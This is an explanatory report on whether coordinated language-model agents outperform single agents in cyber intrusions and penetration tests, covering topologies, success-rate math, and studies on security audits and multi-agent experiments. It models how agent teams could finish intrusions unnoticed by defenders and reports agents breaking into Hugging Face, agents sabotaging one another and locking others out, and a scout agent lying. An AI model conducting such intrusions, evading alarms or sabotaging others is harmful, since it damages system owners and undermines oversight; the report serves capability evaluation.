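# Coordinated language-model agents in cyber operations: what they add and how to test it

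## What are coordinated agents, and what would they do in a cyber operation?

Coordinated language-model agents are two or more running copies of a language model that work on the same job and act on information from one another. In a cyber operation, the job is to get into computer systems, with the owner's permission in a security test and without it in an attack. One copy might map a company's network while another studies its website and a third decides what each should try next. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) counted two papers on agents for security testing in 2023 and 37 in 2025, and many of the newer systems split the work among several agents.

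It is hard to establish what coordination adds, because a group of agents usually also uses more compute than a single agent would. Many of the terms below help separate the effect of coordination from the effect of the extra compute.

### Instances, agents and orchestrators

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) defines a large language model as a neural network that learns from vast quantities of text to predict the next word or token. A token is a word or a piece of one, and developers use tokens to measure the length of a text and the cost of running a model. An instance is one running copy of a model. Each instance has its own context window, the text it can take into account at once, which includes its instructions, its earlier steps and the results so far. Two instances of the same model start with the same general knowledge, but any information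 one gathers stays in its own window until software copies it into the other's.

An agent is a model instance that uses tools in a loop. The model writes a command, software runs it and adds the output to the context window, and the model chooses what to do next. The loop repeats until the agent finishes or its budget runs out. The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies the tools, memory, instructions, and any links to other agents.

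An orchestrator is an agent or program that divides work among other agents, called subagents or workers, and combines their results. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a commercial system for searching the web. A lead agent receives a question, writes a plan and saves it outside its context window, because the window loses text once it passes 200,000 tokens. It then starts subagents, each with a separate window and a specific question. They search at the same time and send back condensed findings, and the lead agent decides whether to start more.

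In Anthropic's data, agents used about four times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many. A fair comparison between a single agent and a multi-agent system therefore gives both the same total budget of tokens, money or time, counted across all agents.

### Intrusions, and how people test for them

The glossary entry *vulnerability* from NIST, the US standards agency, defines the term as a weakness in an information system, or in the procedures and controls around it, that a threat source could exploit. An exploit is the method or code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the people responsible for fixing it do not yet know about. Once it is public, it becomes an n-day or one-day vulnerability, as TechTarget's *zero-day (computer)* explains. An agent can look up an n-day but has to discover a zero-day for itself.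 A validated finding is a reported vulnerability for which a separate check has shown that the exploit works.

In a penetration test, experts simulate an attack so that the owner can fix weaknesses before a real attacker finds them. He and colleagues list these stages:

- **Reconnaissance:** the tester gathers information about the organisation's machines, services and people.
- **Scanning:** the tester looks for vulnerabilities in what reconnaissance has turned up.
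- **Exploitation:** the tester uses a vulnerability to gain a first foothold.
- **Privilege escalation:** the tester turns limited access to a machine into fuller control of it.
- **Lateral movement:** the tester goes from that machine to others on the network.
- **Reporting:** the tester writes up the results, at the point where a criminal would steal data or cause damage.

Evaluators of AI models mostly use two kinds of exercise. In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Even the hardest of these tasks test particular skills in isolation. In a cyber range, an agent attempts a multi-stage intrusion on a simulated network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a range with 32 steps, from reconnaissance to takeover of the whole network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*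 estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Two OpenAI models have since solved a much harder range in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) includes ten shorter ranges, with only 14 challenges between them.

### Five arrangements

Researchers describe a group of agents by its communication topology, which is who sends messages to whom. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four kinds of group, classified by topology, and several later studies use the same scheme. The table adapts that scheme. In it, *n* is the number of agents, *k* the number of steps each takes in a round, *d* the number of rounds in which peers exchange messages, and *r* the number of rounds in which an orchestrator hands out work.

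| Arrangement | Who sends what to whom | Approximate model calls |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | No messages; everything stays in one history | *k* |
| Independent parallel runs | No messages between agents; each hands in a result at the end | *nk* |
| Peers | Each agent sends its findings to the others between rounds | *dnk* |
| Central orchestrator | The orchestrator sends out subtasks; workers send back findings | *rnk* + *r* |
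| Hierarchy | The orchestrator instructs team leads, who instruct workers; findings travel back up | Grows with every layer |

The last column shows why budgets matter when comparing teams with single agents. Five agents that each take as many steps as a single agent make five times as many calls, even without communicating. Kim and colleagues therefore matched the maximum total number of steps, which gave each team member fewer steps than the single agent.

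Real systems mix these arrangements. Kim and colleagues' fourth kind of group is a hybrid, in which workers answer to an orchestrator and also message each other. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes a version in which agents communicate freely within each team, with central direction across teams. Peers can also write to a shared message pool instead of addressing one another, which *InconLens* (2026) lists as a separate type. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 had used a message board of this sort.

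Two systems with the same label can behave quite differently. In *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, David and Gervais (2026) built a single agent and four kinds of group for security auditing, with the same prompts, tools and budget per run. Their peers scan a target separately, share no evidence, and each cast one vote for the most likely type of vulnerability. Their orchestrator writes an ordered list of suspected vulnerabilities, but a specialist tests only the top one. The peers' scores therefore measure voting, and agents that traded evidence halfway through could do much better or much worse.

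Even independent runs need a rule for merging their results. Kim and colleagues joined all the outputs without comparing them. The system in *Agents that Matter* (2026) returns the first successful attempt. David and Gervais kept the best of three results, ranking them first by whether the exploit had passed validation and then by the agent's confidence. Keeping the best result is a reasonable default for security work, because it is often possible to check whether an exploit works. With a written analysis, though, nobody may be able to tell which version is best. A poor merging rule will make independent runs look weaker than they are.

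Kim and colleagues also distinguish communication, which means passing messages, from coordination, which means strategically directing what agents do. An orchestrator does both. The term "coordinated system" is broader than their definition of coordination. It covers any two or more agents whose actions depend on information from one another, including peers that share findings without a leader.

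### One test, two arrangements

A hypothetical forty-person accounting firm hires a security company to test its network. The contract lists the systems in scope and sets the goal of reading a harmless marker file that the firm has placed on an internal server. The testers have three agents and 30 million tokens.

Suppose they choose independent parallel runs, giving each agent the same brief and 10 million tokens. Agent A gains a foothold through a weakness in the firm's website, then uses up its tokens failing to get any further. Agent B finds an employee's login details but never finds the machine that accepts them. Agent C finds the machine but has no login. None of them reaches the file, although between them they had what they needed. A person comparing the three reports would probably spot the connection, but by then the agents would have no tokens left to act on it.

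Now suppose Agent A acts as orchestrator, with the same 30 million tokens for the whole group. It sends B to search documents and C to map the internal machines, and both report back after each subtask. B reports the login details, and C reports the locked machine. A tells C to try the login details on that machine, and C reaches the file. A checking program outside the group then confirms the contents of the marker, so the testers have a validated finding to give the firm.

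Coordination could easily have hurt the operation instead. The orchestrator uses tokens to read reports and write instructions, leaving fewer for the work itself. If B's summary omits the login details because they looked unimportant, A never receives them. If A decides early that the website is the way in, both workers may pursue a dead end that at least one of three independent agents would have avoided.

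### What "multi-agent" and "orchestration" can mean

People use "multi-agent" for systems that have little in common. Sometimes it means only that many copies of an agent run at once and never communicate. One agent would get the same results as these independent parallel runs, but more slowly, if it made the same attempts in sequence and started afresh each time.

Elsewhere the term means one program that calls a model in several roles in turn, such as planner, critic and writer. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (Xu et al., 2026) observes that most current multi-agent systems use the same model throughout and vary only the instructions, the tools and the place in the sequence. The paper proves that a single agent can reproduce such a workflow. At each step, the agent receives the next role's instructions and the history that role would have seen. Because the model has the same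 input as in the original workflow, it produces the same distribution of outputs. The single agent also needs less computation, since it can reuse stored results for text it has already processed.

The proof assumes that tools always respond to the same input in the same way, that the choice of the next role depends only on the visible history and tool outputs, and that any randomness in generating text matches. A live network can easily break the first condition, because a server may refuse a request at one moment and accept it at the next. The proof also assumes one shared history, so it doesn't cover the agents that matter most for a large intrusion, which work simultaneously in separate context windows, as Anthropic's subagents do.

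Researchers in the older field of multi-agent systems set a more demanding standard, under which agents are long-lived and influence one another. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) argues for bringing that field's work on roles, norms and trust into systems based on language models. Some of this influence arises without anyone designing it. *Contemporary Agent Technology* reports studies in which groups of agents settled on shared names in a coordination game without central direction or a programmed rule. Similar conventions might form among agents that stay on an operation for days, but a short test with one orchestrator and two workers would be unlikely to reveal them.

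"Orchestration" is similarly ambiguous. *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark from the AI security company Irregular, uses the word for one model's ability to combine techniques, information and decisions over a long operation. Irregular acknowledges that the benchmark does not yet comprehensively cover coordination between several instances. The company's later scoring system, presented in *Introducing SOLVE+*, uses the word in the same sense. It rates the planning and orchestration that a scenario demands and adds a fifth of that rating, at most two points, to the scenario's difficulty. Completing a scenario with a high rating shows that a model can carry out a long plan, but not how well it would work as one of several agents.

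### Two gains and their sum

When a team outperforms one agent, the advantage can come from making several attempts or from sharing information between them. Let *A* be the success rate of one agent, *B* that of independent parallel runs, and *C* that of a coordinated system, all with the same total budget. Then:

- parallelism gain = *B* − *A*
- communication gain = *C* − *B*
- parallelism gain + communication gain = (*B* − *A*) + (*C* − *B*) = *C* − *A*

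*B* cancels, so the two gains add up to the difference between the team and the single agent. An evaluator who measures only *A* and *C* gets the right total but cannot tell how much each gain contributed.

Either gain can be negative. Three agents with 10 million tokens each may all run out before the last stage of an intrusion that one agent with 30 million would have finished. Parallelism gain also shrinks with correlated failure, the tendency of similar agents to fail on the same tasks for the same reasons. If three copies always succeed or fail together, keeping the best result is no better than running one copy on a third of the budget.

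This split has a precedent outside security. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) studied systems in which five agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. It compared the final result with a simple majority vote on the agents' initial answers. With one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.05% across seven benchmarks, the vote 76.91%, and the best form of debate 73.77%. Voting added 4.86 points and debate then removed 3.14, so comparing only the debating team with the single agent would show a 1.72-point gain and wrongly credit it to the discussion. A second small model, Llama3.1-8B, showed the same pattern, with voting adding 10.39 points and the best form of debate removing 2.52.

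These figures don't exactly measure the two gains defined above, because the budgets differ. The five voters generated five answers and the single agent's score reflects only one, so some of the 4.86 points may come from the extra computation. Budget differences are less likely to explain the loss from debate, since the debaters used more computation than the voters and still did worse. But the tasks were short questions with no network to explore, and all the agents had the same information. In the accounting firm's network, the agents needed to communicate only because some had information that others lacked.

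A fixed budget also doesn't account for elapsed time. Three agents working in parallel for an hour use three agent-hours, but the client waits only one hour. Anthropic cut the time for complex research queries by up to 90% by running subagents and tools in parallel. A team whose two gains sum to zero could still finish an intrusion before defenders respond, so evaluators need to record elapsed time separately from the total budget.

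## Why might several agents achieve more than one, and what works against it?

A group of agents can try more approaches than one agent, finish sooner, and build on whatever any member finds. Because each agent has its own context window, they can also specialise and check each other's work. All of this uses tokens, and a single agent can often get similar benefits with fewer tokens by retrying, starting afresh or checking its own work for longer.

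### Wider search

Suppose an agent has probability *p* of breaking into a particular target in one run. If *n* runs are independent, the chance that they all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.5, two runs succeed 75% of the time and three runs 87.5%.

The formula is correct for one target, but evaluators usually know only the average success rate over many targets, and using that average gives too high a figure. Suppose half the targets are easy, with a success rate of 0.9, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.1, so the average is still 0.5. Three runs per target would break into 99.9% of the easy targets but only 27.1% of the hard ones, or 63.5% overall. Many of the extra runs go to targets that the first run would have broken into.

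The remedy is to apply the formula to each target separately and then average the results, as *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) does in its theory of how extra compute improves security checks. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove that applying the formula to the average success rate instead gives an upper limit for two or more runs. Real results reach that limit only if every target is equally hard.

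The error can be large. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) examined five runs by each of 16 models on 99 coding problems and counted how many problems each model passed all five times. Predictions that treated the problems as equally hard were off by about 34 percentage points. When difficulty varies, a model passes more problems every time than its average success rate suggests. Assuming equal difficulty also underestimates how many problems it fails every time.

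Hard targets also mean that further progress can take many more runs. Bay and Yearick show that if success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, the share of unsolved targets eventually falls as a power of *n*, the number of runs. In an unfavourable case, halving that share takes four times as many runs, and halving it again takes sixteen times the original number. Some targets may also be impossible for the model. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* constructs two sets of tasks with the same average success rate, 10%, and the same correlation between runs. With enough runs, the model solves every task in one set but never more than 52.6% of the other, because it has no chance on the rest. An evaluator generally can't tell from a limited number of runs which kind of set they have, so ten failures on a target may mean that it is out of reach or only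 that it is hard.

A successful attempt is useful only if someone recognises it. Bay and Yearick reanalysed the answers of a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to 500 mathematics problems, with 256 attempts at each. The correct answer appeared at least once for 88% of the problems, but it was the most common answer for only 45%. Choosing the most common answer had almost stopped improving results after about 64 attempts. Success is easier to recognise in an intrusion, because a program can check whether an agent has read the marker file. But an orchestrator has no such check when it decides halfway through which of three suspected weaknesses to pursue.

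Copies of one model may also search less widely than their number suggests. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several examples. When 30 agents running on the same model started building a game at the same moment, 18 of them created a branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, called "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, and more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another.

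The formula can still hold when agents behave similarly, since their runs may still be independent for any given target. But similar behaviour pushes the success rate on each target towards 0% or 100%. If every copy starts with the website, nearly all will breach a firm with a weak website, but perhaps none will breach a firm with a strong website and a weak mail server. This is one argument for an orchestrator, which can send agents to different places. Different models or different starting information might help too. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments because their backgrounds will differ.

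### Building on one another's progress

In an operation with several stages, agents can also start from the furthest point any of them has reached. Suppose an intrusion has six stages and an agent has a 0.7 chance of getting through each stage in one try. A run with one try per stage succeeds with probability 0.7⁶, or 11.8%. If four agents each make such a run without communicating, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − 0.118)⁴, or 39%.

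If the four agents report after every stage, then as soon as one gets through, all four begin the next stage from there. The group fails a stage only if all four tries fail, which has probability 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. Its chance of completing all six stages is (1 − 0.3⁴)⁶, or 95%.

A single agent also succeeds 95% of the time if it is allowed up to four tries at each stage and keeps its place after a failure, because the same calculation applies. All three arrangements have the same maximum budget of 24 tries. In the terms of the previous section, the communication gain is about 56 percentage points, the parallelism gain is about minus 56, and the team has no overall advantage over the single agent. An evaluator who compared the team only with four separate runs would conclude that coordination had greatly improved the result.

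The single agent moves on from each stage as soon as a try succeeds, so it needs about 8.3 tries on average. The team takes at most six rounds but makes four tries at once in each, some of them unnecessary. If every try takes an hour, the single agent takes about 40% longer than the team on average, and up to four times as long when it is unlucky, but the team makes almost three times as many tries.

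Those extra tries also give defenders more chances to notice. Suppose each try has a 2% chance of raising an alarm, and one alarm ends the operation for the whole team. A team that makes all 24 tries has a 62% chance (0.98²⁴) of staying unnoticed. The table adds this risk to the earlier figures. The average number of tries ignores operations that an alarm cuts short.

| Arrangement | Average tries | Chance of finishing, ignoring alarms | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
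|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, one try per stage | 2.9 | 11.8% | 10% |
| Four separate agents, one try per stage each | 11.8 | 39% | 30% |
| Four agents sharing progress after every stage | 23.5 | 95% | 59% |
| One agent, up to four tries per stage | 8.3 | 95% | 80% |

On these numbers, the patient single agent is the better intruder. The ranking could change if alarms depended on time spent inside the network instead of the number of tries, because the team spends less time there. A group can also keep working after losing members, and some agents in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident did give up their own runs.

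The example generously assumes that every stage is equally hard, every try is independent, and a failed try leaves the stage open for another. Real failures can use up an opportunity, for example by locking an account. Tries at the same stage may also fail for the same reason. In the extreme case, 0.7 could mean that any try succeeds at 70% of stages and no try succeeds at the other 30%. Retrying and sharing would then achieve nothing, and all four arrangements would finish 11.8% of the time.

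The example also assumes that agents share information instantly, completely and without overhead. Anthropic's experiments cast doubt on whether sharing is complete. Groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. The facts that all the agents knew favoured the wrong option, but adding the facts each known to only one agent should have led them to the right one. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. Choosing at random would have been right half the time, and one agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

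Either the agent with the decisive fact failed to mention it, or it did not insist on it once the others agreed. In the accounting-firm example, the agent with the login details would have to report them and persuade the others that they matter.

### Separate contexts and specialisation

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* attributes much of the benefit of subagents to the extra tokens they can use. A system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on an internal test. Anthropic also analyzed results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and found that token use explained 80% of the variation in performance, although the models it tested are now old.

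A fresh context has a benefit of its own, which researchers have measured in software development. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026), agents rebuilt whole programs from their documentation and a working copy they could run. On three hard tasks, a single agent worked for 8 to 12 hours, until its score was rising only slowly. The researchers then continued from the same code with one agent that resumed the old conversation and another that started with an empty context window and cleared it every three hours.

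The fresh sessions made faster progress in the first hour on all three tasks, with both OpenAI models tested. In one comparison, the resumed agent spent that hour on the only open item in its notes, and six hours later it still passed the same tests. The fresh sessions reread the manual, tried a wider range of checks and passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour. In the other five comparisons, the fresh sessions and the resumed agent ended close together.

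Lyu and colleagues also started a new team of agents from the same code. The team improved the program sooner than the chain of fresh sessions did, but not by more at equal cost. One agent can therefore get much of the benefit of separate contexts by clearing its context window from time to time. In the six-stage example, four tries in one long conversation may repeat the same mistake, so an agent that retries should probably start some tries in a fresh context.

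Separate contexts also split up information that an agent may need in one place. Kim and colleagues found that, with matched compute, agents under a central orchestrator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. Independent agents scored 70% lower than a single agent on planning in a game where each step depends on earlier ones. Both percentages are relative to the single agent's score. The researchers attribute the lower score to splitting a fixed budget, which leaves each agent too little for long chains of reasoning and complicated tools. An intrusion contains both kinds of work. Agents can study a website and search public documents separately, but moving through a network depends on what happened at the previous machine.

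Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to hurt performance on tasks where a single agent already scored above about 45%. That threshold is rough. Their statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in results, and the tasks did not include intrusions.

Specialisation also depends on separate contexts. In Anthropic's 45-agent search for software vulnerabilities, agents built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of discovery. In another Anthropic experiment, assigning roles in advance made little difference. Groups of agents built a text-based fantasy game over 12 hours, with a shared forum and a shared store of code. Some groups were told only to form teams, some received a list of team roles, and some had an agent acting as chief executive. The games were bad under all three arrangements.

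Anthropic found that the groups merged a smaller share of their pull requests (proposals to add code to the shared version) as they grew from 10 agents to 80. The share fell most steeply for two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, these models opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, but completed few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned the work.

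Two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, merged most of their pull requests, largely by having each agent keep to files it had mostly written itself. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with substantial work on shared files. Agents can therefore reach a high merge rate with good teamwork or with hardly any, so an evaluator would need to measure both their output and how much they depended on one another. In an intrusion, working separately may be fine while agents examine different machines, but it may work less well once they have to combine access from several places.

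### Checking one another's work

A second agent can catch errors that the first one missed. How much this helps depends on what share of the first agent's reports are correct. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* gives an example in which only 1% of reports are correct, and a checker accepts 90% of correct reports and 1% of incorrect ones. Out of 10,000 reports, the checker accepts 90 correct ones and 99 incorrect ones, so fewer than half of the accepted reports are correct.

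Suppose a second checker with the same error rates reviews the accepted reports. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first checker's, about 81 correct reports and one incorrect report remain, so almost 99% of the findings are real. If it makes exactly the same mistakes, it accepts all 189 reports. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* warns against multiplying the error rates of checkers that share failure modes, and two instances of one model may well share them. Testing an exploit in a safe copy of the system gives better evidence than another agent's opinion.

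Kim and colleagues found that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and 4.4-fold when they worked under a central orchestrator. The orchestrator could catch some mistakes before combining the results. Part of the difference may come from how the study merged the independent runs, since a simple check at the end might have removed many of the errors.

A single agent can also do more of its own checking. Lyu and colleagues tested this on 16 hard programming tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, the first of three successive OpenAI models in the study. Working alone, the model tended to stop as soon as its own checks passed, even when many of the hidden tests still failed. Subagents raised its average score by 8.8 points and nearly quadrupled the cost. Adding one sentence that told the single agent to probe the original program before writing its own raised the average by 6.7 points and the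 cost by 50%.

The average somewhat overstates how much the added sentence typically helped. Its median gain was only 1.3 points, compared with 4.9 for subagents, so a few tasks account for much of the improvement. On one of them, rebuilding a database tool, the single agent passed 47% of the hidden tests without the added sentence, 75% with it, and 77% with subagents. With the newest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, single agents worked much longer before stopping. The average gain from subagents shrank to 2.8 points, and the added sentence slightly lowered the score. Newer models may therefore leave less for a second agent to catch, at least where they can compare their work with a correct example, which an intruder lacks for most of an operation.

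Agents also have to decide whether to believe one another. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent chose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have identified the liar from the contradictions. As that rate rose, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. An intrusion team faces a similar problem if one agent reports a decoy server as a valuable find.

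More scepticism could help agents deal with liars but make it harder for one agent to convince the others of an unwelcome fact. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so one model can have both skills. In a third experiment, Anthropic gave three agents conflicting instructions about the same software without telling them about each other, and agents on every model began sabotaging one another's work. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of their 120 runs, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement.

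### The price of speed

Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, says in Patel's interview *Noam Brown* (2026) that models give better answers when they think for longer, but that users will not wait indefinitely. Several agents can save time by thinking in parallel. Brown considers this less efficient than one agent thinking for longer, because no single agent has all the context.

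*The Great Escape* (Fetterman, 2026), an analysis for the security group Cisco Talos, repeats Brown's example of four agents working for half as long as one agent would. If the single agent needs ten hours, the four finish in five but use 20 agent-hours in total, so the user pays twice as much to get the answer in half the time.

Four agents don't finish a job four times as fast as one, partly because some steps have to wait for others. Under Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, if a fraction *s* of a job has to happen in sequence, *n* workers can speed it up by a factor of at most 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*). When a third of the job is sequential, four agents can at best double the speed, and no number of agents can more than triple it. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) draws the analogy with multi-agent systems and cites experiments with AutoGen, a software framework for them,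 in which adding agents saved progressively less time as their number rose from two to eight.

The bill doubles because agents exchange messages, read the same background material and duplicate each other's work. Amdahl's law doesn't explain this increase, since a waiting agent need not use any tokens. In early versions of Anthropic's research system, vague instructions led two subagents to investigate the same supply chains. The lead agent also waited for each batch of subagents to finish, so one slow search could delay the whole system.

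Sometimes the extra money buys no time at all. Lyu and colleagues compared a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent with a team on 30 randomly chosen tasks from each of two programming benchmarks:

| Benchmark and arrangement | Final score | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, one agent | 67.7% | 26.6 minutes | $3.02 |
| NL2Repo, team | 70.6% | 19.3 minutes | $11.56 |
| ProgramBench, one agent | 76.2% | 39.3 minutes | $5.69 |
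| ProgramBench, team | 77.4% | 40.2 minutes | $18.32 |

On NL2Repo, the team finished about a quarter sooner than a single agent, at 3.8 times the cost. After five minutes, the team scored 47.2% and the single agent 16.9%, because the tests check each part of the software separately and the team wrote the parts in parallel. On ProgramBench, the team took slightly longer than a single agent and cost more than three times as much. ProgramBench tests the whole program, so nothing passes until an agent has written the file that connects the parts. An intrusion with one final objective looks more like ProgramBench, although a team may save time in early stages such as reconnaissance.

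OpenAI sells an "ultra" setting, described in *GPT‑5.6* (2026), that uses four agents by default. Compared with one agent, it raised the score from 71.2% to 74.3% on SEC-Bench Pro, which asks models to demonstrate vulnerabilities in complex software, and from 88.8% to 91.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. OpenAI reports that the four agents took less time but used more tokens, so the comparison can't show how much of the three-point gain on the security test came from coordination and how much from the extra computation.

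Ramez Naam, a writer on technology, argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) that more agents mainly make AI faster and that their help with harder problems has steeply diminishing returns. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, looks like a counterexample because it used 10,000 agents, which consumed 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. But Brown attributes that result mainly to a strong underlying model. Brown gave the use of many agents at most 10% of the credit, according to *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*, 许's report on the interview for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

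Even so, 88 hours is far shorter than the years that one agent might have needed. Speed also matters in a cyber operation with a deadline. An attacker racing to use a vulnerability before the owner fixes it may be willing to pay double to finish in half the time. The accounting firm's testers have a week in their contract, so they would probably do better to let one agent keep trying.

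## Do teams beat a single agent on the same budget?

In security work, the clearest gain so far comes from running the same agent several times and keeping the best result, which costs more but requires no communication. In a controlled comparison of 600 runs, teams that communicated did worse than these repeated solo runs, although their members could tell one another very little. Outside security, teams have beaten single agents on equal budgets mainly when the task was to gather separate pieces of information.

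### Six hundred security audits

David and Gervais tested their five arrangements on 20 small programs, ten web services and ten compiled C programs. Each had one known vulnerability that an agent could reach over a network connection. Every arrangement audited every program with and without access to the source code, using each of three models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2. This gave 600 runs, or 120 per arrangement. A finding counted as validated only if it included a working exploit and the correct vulnerability type.

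| Arrangement | Validated, all runs | With source code (95% interval) | Without source code (95% interval) | Cost per validated finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 50.8% | 68.3% (50.0–85.0) | 33.3% (16.7–51.7) | $0.058 |
| Three independent agents | 64.2% | 75.0% (56.7–90.0) | 53.3% (33.3–73.3) | $0.143 |
| Three voting peers | 45.8% | 66.7% (46.7–85.0) | 25.0% (10.0–41.7) | $0.212 |
| Central orchestrator | 36.7% | 53.3% (33.3–73.3) | 20.0% (8.3–35.0) | $0.115 |
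| Hybrid | 51.7% | 71.7% (53.3–88.3) | 31.7% (15.0–48.3) | $0.155 |

The intervals are wide because there were only 20 programs, and some were much harder than others. A hard program lowers every arrangement's score, so the intervals overlap even where one arrangement did consistently better. Comparing the arrangements program by program removes most of this effect. Compared this way, three independent agents beat one agent by 20.0 percentage points without source code (95% interval 8.3 to 33.3) and by 6.7 points with it (95% interval 0.0 to 15.0), so the advantage with source code may be negligible.

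The type of program and access to its code mattered more than how the agents were arranged. Agents produced validated findings in 74.3% of runs on web services and 25.3% of runs on C programs. The three models had similar success rates, between 47.5% and 52.0%, but GPT-5.2 cost more than five times as much per finding as Kimi K2.

### Three attempts for three times the money

Cost per finding understates how much more the independent agents spent, because it divides their spending by a larger number of successes. Multiplying it by the success rate gives the average spending per run, which is 2.9 cents for one agent (5.8 cents × 0.508) and 9.2 cents for three independent agents (14.3 cents × 0.642), about three times as much. The same calculation for all five arrangements, at 120 runs each, gives a total of $40.88, exactly what David and Gervais report paying the model providers.

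Every arrangement had the same maximum budget per run. Most runs finished well before the time limit, and the average run took two and a half of the 30 minutes allowed. The single agent spent only a third as much as the independent agents, so their 13-point lead is not a gain from parallelism. With the same money, the single agent could have made three fresh attempts in sequence or one longer attempt, which the study did not test.

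The winning arrangement is repeated sampling, since its three workers exchanged no information. It was also slower, with a median time to a validated finding of 112 seconds, compared with 53 for one agent. This may be partly because the system compares all three results before returning one, and partly because its additional successes came on harder programs.

If every run independently had a 50.8% chance of success, the formula for repeated runs would predict that three agents succeed 88% of the time (1 − (1 − 0.508)³). They succeeded 64.2% of the time, so their failures were correlated, as the results for individual programs also show. Counting each program once with source code and once without gives 40 cases, each with 15 runs across the arrangements and models. In 11 cases all 15 runs succeeded and in another 11 none did, so extra attempts could make a difference only in the remaining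 18.

Applying the formula to each of the 40 cases and averaging the results predicts a success rate of 63%, almost exactly the 64% that the three agents achieved. The estimate is rough because each case's rate combines all five arrangements and all three models. But it suggests that differences in difficulty between cases can account for nearly all of the gap between 88% and 64%.

Agents also failed some of the hard cases for the same reason. In 49 runs, all on the same four C programs with source code available, the agents named the right type of vulnerability but could not demonstrate it. None of the 60 runs in that setting produced a working exploit. Another copy of the same agent would probably have stalled at the same point.

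In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a single GPT-5 agent three times on each of 30 web-based capture-the-flag challenges. It succeeded in 45 of 90 runs (50%) and solved 19 challenges (63%) at least once. If the challenges had been equally difficult and the runs independent, the expected share solved at least once would have been 87.5%. Two designs with additional roles also solved 19 challenges each. Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, solved 19 as well, with a different model (Opus 4.5) and only one attempt at each challenge.

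The best GPT-5 design and Claude Code failed on the same categories of challenge, partly because neither system had a browser, which one category required to run the code on a page. Other failures seem to reflect a shared blind spot. Agents searched for familiar technical faults and overlooked mistakes in the application's own rules, such as a purchase process that lets a user skip a step. Adding more copies of the same agent would not fix either problem, though a browser might fix the first.

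### How little the communicating teams could say

The voting, central and hybrid designs in David and Gervais's study were weak tests of communication because they allowed fewer attempts than the single agent had. The single agent tested its whole list of suspected vulnerabilities in turn until one worked. The central orchestrator tested only its top suspicion, the voting peers could try the runner-up in their vote if their first choice failed, and the hybrid tested the orchestrator's first choice and one alternative from a second branch.

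The ranking of the arrangements largely follows the number of suspicions each could test:

| Arrangement | What it could test | Validated findings |
|---|---|---|
| Central orchestrator | One suspicion | 36.7% |
| Three voting peers | Two suspicions | 45.8% |
| Hybrid | Two suspicions, one from each branch | 51.7% |
| One agent | One full list | 50.8% |
| Three independent agents | Three full lists | 64.2% |

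Comparing the voting peers with the independent agents comes closest to measuring the gain from communication, because the two cost about the same per run (9.7 and 9.2 cents). The voting peers succeeded 18 percentage points less often. This is good evidence against reducing three investigations to a vote when a program can check every suspicion, but not against sharing evidence. The central design is harder to judge. It cost 4.2 cents per run, less than half as much as the independent agents, but it did worse than the single agent, which cost even less.

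The programs gave agents little reason to communicate. Each was 15 to 44 lines long, so one agent could read all the source code at once. The accounting firm's network, by contrast, split vital information between agents.

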